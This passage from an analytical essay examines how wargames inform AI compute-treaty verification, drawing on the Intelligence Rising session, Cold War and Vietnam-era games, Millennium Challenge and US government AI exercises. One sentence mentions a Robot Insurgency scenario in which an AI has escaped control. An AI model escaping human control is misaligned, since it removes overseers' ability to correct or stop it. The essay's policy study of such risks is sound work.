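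| Inspectors on site | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are training models or running finished ones | The MIRI draft's starting point; needs very intrusive access |
| Controls built into chips | Whether a chip has a valid licence or has reached a limit | Still in development |
| Special hardware in data centres, with a jointly checked centre to process the results | Whether computations followed the rules, without revealing their contents | Perhaps a few years away, with serious effort |

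*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining several of these methods, but says that not all are ready, particularly those that involve hardware changes. The method in the last row is the most similar to the British-Norwegian information barrier. Both governments would inspect a neutral data centre and its software until they were satisfied that it did only what they had agreed. The data centre would then examine records that neither side could read, and report whether the rules had been kept, as the facilitator did in the card game.

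None of these methods would detect a researcher's new idea, so the MIRI draft's limits on research would probably rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence. Outsiders have exposed important violations before. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the breach afterwards. A game that lets only inspectors find violations leaves out disclosures like this.

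AI also changes a lot in the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for preparation. As algorithms improve, monitoring that was good enough for the largest data centres at the start would have to cover much smaller ones.

Most treaty games skip this preparation by giving players working inspectors on the first turn. A designer could instead make players pay for verification before they can use it. Each year, both states could put chips or money into a joint project, and after several years their odds of finding a cluster would improve. Players who waited until they wanted a treaty would have no way to check it. They could also disagree about paying for equipment that might reveal their own secrets, as real governments do. American officials rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared it would expose commercial secrets.

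### How the Singapore Agreement broke

In one online session of *Intelligence Rising*, players agreed on limits without agreeing on how to check them. Two people played the United States, and three others played China, the Chinese company Tencent and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The facilitator and several players later published their recollections.

The American players spent six years of game time on a deal to stop most research into more powerful AI and focus on safety. They named it the Singapore Agreement after the voice channel where they negotiated. The United States would police Alphabet, and China would police Tencent. The early version had no arbiter and gave governments no way to confirm that the others were complying. It also did not bind companies that nobody was playing, and those companies continued their research.

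Meanwhile, China had been secretly building up its ability to launch cyberattacks since the first turn. When the Americans realised how far ahead it was, they told Alphabet that they would ignore any research it did on cyber weapons, which the agreement forbade. Alphabet's player went further and began work on human-level AI. The Americans had already used both of their actions for that turn, and they did nothing in the two minutes they had to respond.

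China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and computers, and the United States replied with nuclear weapons. Alphabet's final attempt to build general AI failed on a dice roll, and a Chinese-led coalition took over the world.

Alphabet's player wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so everyone found out immediately. The facilitator, who was caught off guard by the move, wrote afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project from the US government and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. In terms of the inspection game, he had unintentionally set the chance of detection at 100%.

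Without that ruling, a roll might have kept the project hidden. China would then have had no public breach to respond to, and Alphabet would have kept the researchers it lost in the attack. The session therefore can't show that cheats on an AI treaty get caught, or that a breach leads to war. It does show that a government may help its own company break an agreement that the government itself proposed. Inspectors who relied on the United States to police Alphabet would have learned nothing about the project.

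Players also recalled a breach of trust that no dice roll would have produced. An American player had drafted a clause in which China promised not to hack anyone and gave up some of its cyber power. China's player left the clause out of the revised text, and the American, under time pressure, signed without noticing. China later used its cyber power against Alphabet, which the signed text did not forbid. Organisers can catch this kind of failure by keeping every draft and asking each player, before the debrief, to write down what they think they signed.

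## What a policymaker can take from a game

An official who watched the Singapore Agreement collapse in a game session could learn to check the final text before signing a treaty. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI treaties lead to nuclear war, even though that also happened in the session. A minister is more likely to hear the mistaken conclusion because it is more memorable.

Advocates of games often say that past exercises changed what governments did. Good evidence for this would show what officials intended before they played, that they later chose differently, and that the game was the reason. The most famous cases usually lack evidence that the game caused the change.

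### Berlin and the hotline

In August 1961, nine days after East Germany began to close the border in Berlin, Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, invited colleagues to a secret game about the crisis (*Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, 1961). He gave it the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because he feared the damage if word got out. RAND would prepare the game, using a method that Bloomfield, Schelling and a colleague had worked out the year before. Two teams of four would act for the American and Soviet governments. After four rounds, each team would learn the other's plans and aims.

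The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), an archive record, dates the game to 8–11 September and mentions another at Camp David at the end of the month. People sometimes credit these games with the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. The story is plausible because Schelling helped with the games and favoured such a link, and because players who had to guess a rival's intentions from its troop movements might well have wished for one.

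But the hotline had other origins. A magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had campaigned for one since 1960, and during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 urgent messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. Nitze's memo doesn't show that the games led to the hotline, because he wrote it before anyone played and it doesn't mention a hotline. A stronger case would need a later document in which an official recommended the hotline and cited the games. Without one, the games are at most one of several influences.

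Nitze wrote that a game of this sort could not predict outcomes or test policies, because it had too many arbitrary elements and a single run could not prove much. He wrote that it would instead explore what each side could do. The archive record nevertheless describes the game as designed to "test and analyze" how America should respond. An official who read only that summary would expect more from the game than Nitze, its sponsor, did.

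### Warnings about Vietnam

There is better evidence that the SIGMA games influenced individuals, but they did not change American policy in Vietnam. The Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967 to explore a growing war in Southeast Asia. In game after game, the American team bombed North Vietnam to make it give up, and North Vietnam kept fighting. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, point out that this happened even though the scenario, rules and players changed. After the first game, the team playing the communist side said it had meant to win even if that took years, while the Americans had seemed to aim only at not losing.

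According to the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), the games forecast that American marines would land at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they did, and that more than 500,000 American troops would eventually be in the war. Many players worked for the government that was considering these operations and knew roughly what it might do and when, which makes the dates less impressive. The forecast that bombing would fail was more valuable, because it depended on the enemy.

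Two senior officials, CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball, took the warning seriously, and both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked his boss why they were considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they didn't work. Air Force General Curtis LeMay objected that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage.

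LeMay was wrong about the war, but his objection deserved an answer. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), the archive record for one of that year's games, lists the game's adjudication as free, so umpires judged how much the bombing hurt. An official could fairly have asked the umpires to explain those judgements and then checked them against studies of earlier bombing campaigns. That would have been better than dismissing the game or treating it as proof.

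It is unclear whether President Lyndon Johnson knew of the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led a related study, believed the president had probably read them. This matters for anyone who wants exercises to have more influence, because a direct report to the president might have helped if he never saw the results, but not if he saw them and went ahead anyway.

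By Robert Johnson's own account, his committee could not offer another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory, and the government was unwilling to negotiate a settlement that would probably lead to one. The game therefore gave policymakers a warning that their plan would fail, but no alternative they were prepared to adopt. A compute-treaty exercise could end the same way. If players in every session find that inspections come too late, the organisers should leave time to work on an alternative, such as continuous monitoring or a smaller stock of chips.

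### A nuclear game with a disputed legacy

Advocates make nearly the opposite claim about *Proud Prophet*, a secret American exercise of June 1983. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's top military officer took part, which was rare for a game about nuclear war. The players tried using a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet Union to stop fighting. The Soviet side escalated instead, and the simulated war killed about half a billion people.

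Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part, later argued that the shock led the Reagan administration to drop several reckless ideas about limited nuclear war and to soften its language. He may be right, since the people who could change the plans had been in the game. But other events around then may also have contributed. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, in November a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow, and the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the effects of a nuclear attack. The government also did not abandon the idea of limited nuclear war entirely, since American war plans kept options for limited strikes. To separate the game's effect from that of the other events, historians would need drafts of the plans from before and after June 1983, with the reasons for each change.

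Even complete proof that the game influenced US policy would not show that it was accurate, because there has been no nuclear war between the superpowers to compare it with. Soviet leaders might have escalated as the Soviet team did, or they might have stopped. Reagan's officials may have been right to become more cautious even if the game was wrong, because a small chance of that many deaths justifies caution.

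The SIGMA games were broadly accurate but had little effect, while *Proud Prophet* may have had a large one, though no one could check its accuracy. A vivid exercise can also persuade people of something false. The moderator of *Intelligence Rising* told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong. An official who leaves with that feeling has learned how the organisers see AI, and should look for evidence that their view is right.

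### When the fleet came back

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military exercise that cost about $250 million and involved roughly 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy force, which defended a country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked their fleet with a barrage of missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

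The organisers refloated the fleet and started again, but told Van Riper's enemy force to reveal some of its air defences and not to attack certain troops as they landed. He gave up command in protest, fearing that the military would claim the exercise had validated its new ideas about warfare, when those ideas had failed against an enemy who was free to fight back.

The organisers' defence was partly sound. *Millennium Challenge* was a training event as well as an experiment, with real troops who had come to practise landings and could not sit idle for two weeks. General Peter Pace, then the second most senior American officer, asked whether it was better to stop on the first day or revive the simulated dead and get 13 more days of experiment out of them. Restarting made sense for training, but the rest of the exercise could no longer test how the American plan would do against an opponent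 free to choose its own moves.

Organisers of a treaty exercise might face the same choice. Suppose they want to test an inspection procedure over three days, but one team breaks the treaty in the first hour. They can restart, but their report should say that the treaty collapsed at once and list the rules they changed. Otherwise a minister may read that "the inspections worked" without learning that teams were forbidden to leave the treaty.

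### Governments play the AI race

The American government has rehearsed an AI race with China. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began an exercise in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the two countries would do, including by "playing them against each other". The officials came from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercise ended.

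The Biden administration also restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Sullivan does not say that the exercise led to these controls, and outsiders cannot check because the record is classified.

In The Verge's January 2026 interview, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan says that every scenario in the exercise assumed the export controls would continue. After the exercise, President Trump let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its best chips, to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Sullivan called the assumption perhaps "a failure of imagination", though he had some reason for it, since Trump's first administration had followed a policy similar to Biden's.

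The participants Sullivan listed all worked for the government. Someone playing Nvidia, with a sales target and access to the next president, might have tried to get the controls lifted. A compute-treaty exercise should allow for the same possibility by holding an election halfway through and giving the new president no attachment to the treaty.

RAND has brought AI exercises to many more officials. Girven counts 52 sessions over about a year, covering nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI lists policymakers and foreign partners among the participants. Both describe the aim as preparation, and neither names a government decision that resulted. Decisions can take years to become public, so the lack of a named one is weak evidence that the sessions had no effect.

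Some current policy resembles what players wanted. Participants in *Robot Insurgency* wanted to work with China immediately if an AI had escaped control, and the American–Chinese alert channel that Bessent described would have suited them. But this is weak evidence that the game influenced policy, because anyone worried about an AI accident might propose such a channel, just as anyone worried about nuclear accidents might have proposed the hotline. RAND could collect better evidence by asking officials to write down their plans before a session and again six months later, and then asking what caused any changes.

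### Six questions about a compute treaty

An official who is considering a compute treaty might ask any of the following.

| Question | Is a game the right tool? |
|---|---|
| Who in our government answers a complaint about cheating? | Yes, if the real officials play |
| What can we do about a hidden cluster without exposing the spy who found it? | Yes, with a live opponent |
| Do several small retraining runs count as one large one? | Yes, if each side rules separately on the same case |
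| How likely is war if we disable a rival's data centre? | No. Use intelligence assessments, past crises and forecasters with a known record |
| Is 10²⁴ FLOP the right cap? | No. Test models trained with different amounts of compute, and estimate how fast algorithms are improving |
| What are the odds that the treaty lasts ten years? | No. Use the history of similar treaties and forecasts that state their assumptions |

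The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. A facilitator could hand American officials a complaint on a Friday evening and watch what they do. The Commerce Department may know who bought the chips, the State Department would talk to Beijing, and an intelligence agency may know something it can't share. If each waits for another to reply, the government has found a gap in its own procedures. Officials can look up afterwards who was supposed to be responsible, so the finding holds even if the scenario was unrealistic.

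What a policymaker learns from a game depends on who plays. Nitze wrote that the main benefit of a decision game goes to its participants, so a government can't usefully have outsiders play for it. A consultant playing the commerce secretary would not know which office has the records.

For the hidden cluster, a player might suggest asking to inspect five sites when only one is under suspicion. That would disguise what the spy had revealed, but would use up a quarter of the year's 20 inspections. The opponent might guess the real target anyway and move the chips. After the game, lawyers and intelligence officers can judge whether the idea would work.

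People can read the same agreed text in different ways. A veteran of the early crisis games told WGBH about one in which American, British, French and German players tested a procedure that divided a crisis into three stages, with agreed actions for each. After two and a half days, the players concluded that the procedure had mainly changed the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in, and so whether the conditions for action had arrived.

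A treaty could produce the same argument over retraining. Suppose it forbids anyone to spend more than 10²³ FLOP on retraining a model, but doesn't say whether separate runs add up. A company retrains one model four times, at 4 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run is legal on its own, but together they come to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. An American and a Chinese team can each privately write down whether this is a violation. If their answers differ, the drafters know which sentence to fix. The teams can do this in an afternoon and don't need a catastrophe scenario.

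An official can't get the probability of war from these games. Players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons in the early Berlin games but used them in most games of SIGNAL, so an official could support almost any view by choosing the right game. Forecasters also make mistakes about rare events, but they can keep a record of their predictions, so an official can check how often they were right.

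Policymakers can't use a game to find the right compute cap, because its designer has to decide beforehand how dangerous a system trained with each amount of compute would be. Researchers can instead estimate the cap by training models of increasing size and testing them for dangerous abilities, stopping well before the level that worries them. Policymakers can then use a game to see whether two governments can agree on a procedure for lowering the cap when the estimate changes.

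Policymakers also can't learn from a game how likely a treaty is to last. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of surviving for ten years. At 15% a year, that's about 20%. A few sessions aren't enough to distinguish between these rates, and even a thousand wouldn't be if the players' incentives were unrealistic. Past treaties offer only a rough guide because there are few good comparisons and AI changes faster than missiles did. Officials should therefore plan for a wide range of odds, and could use a game to rehearse the first week after a collapse.
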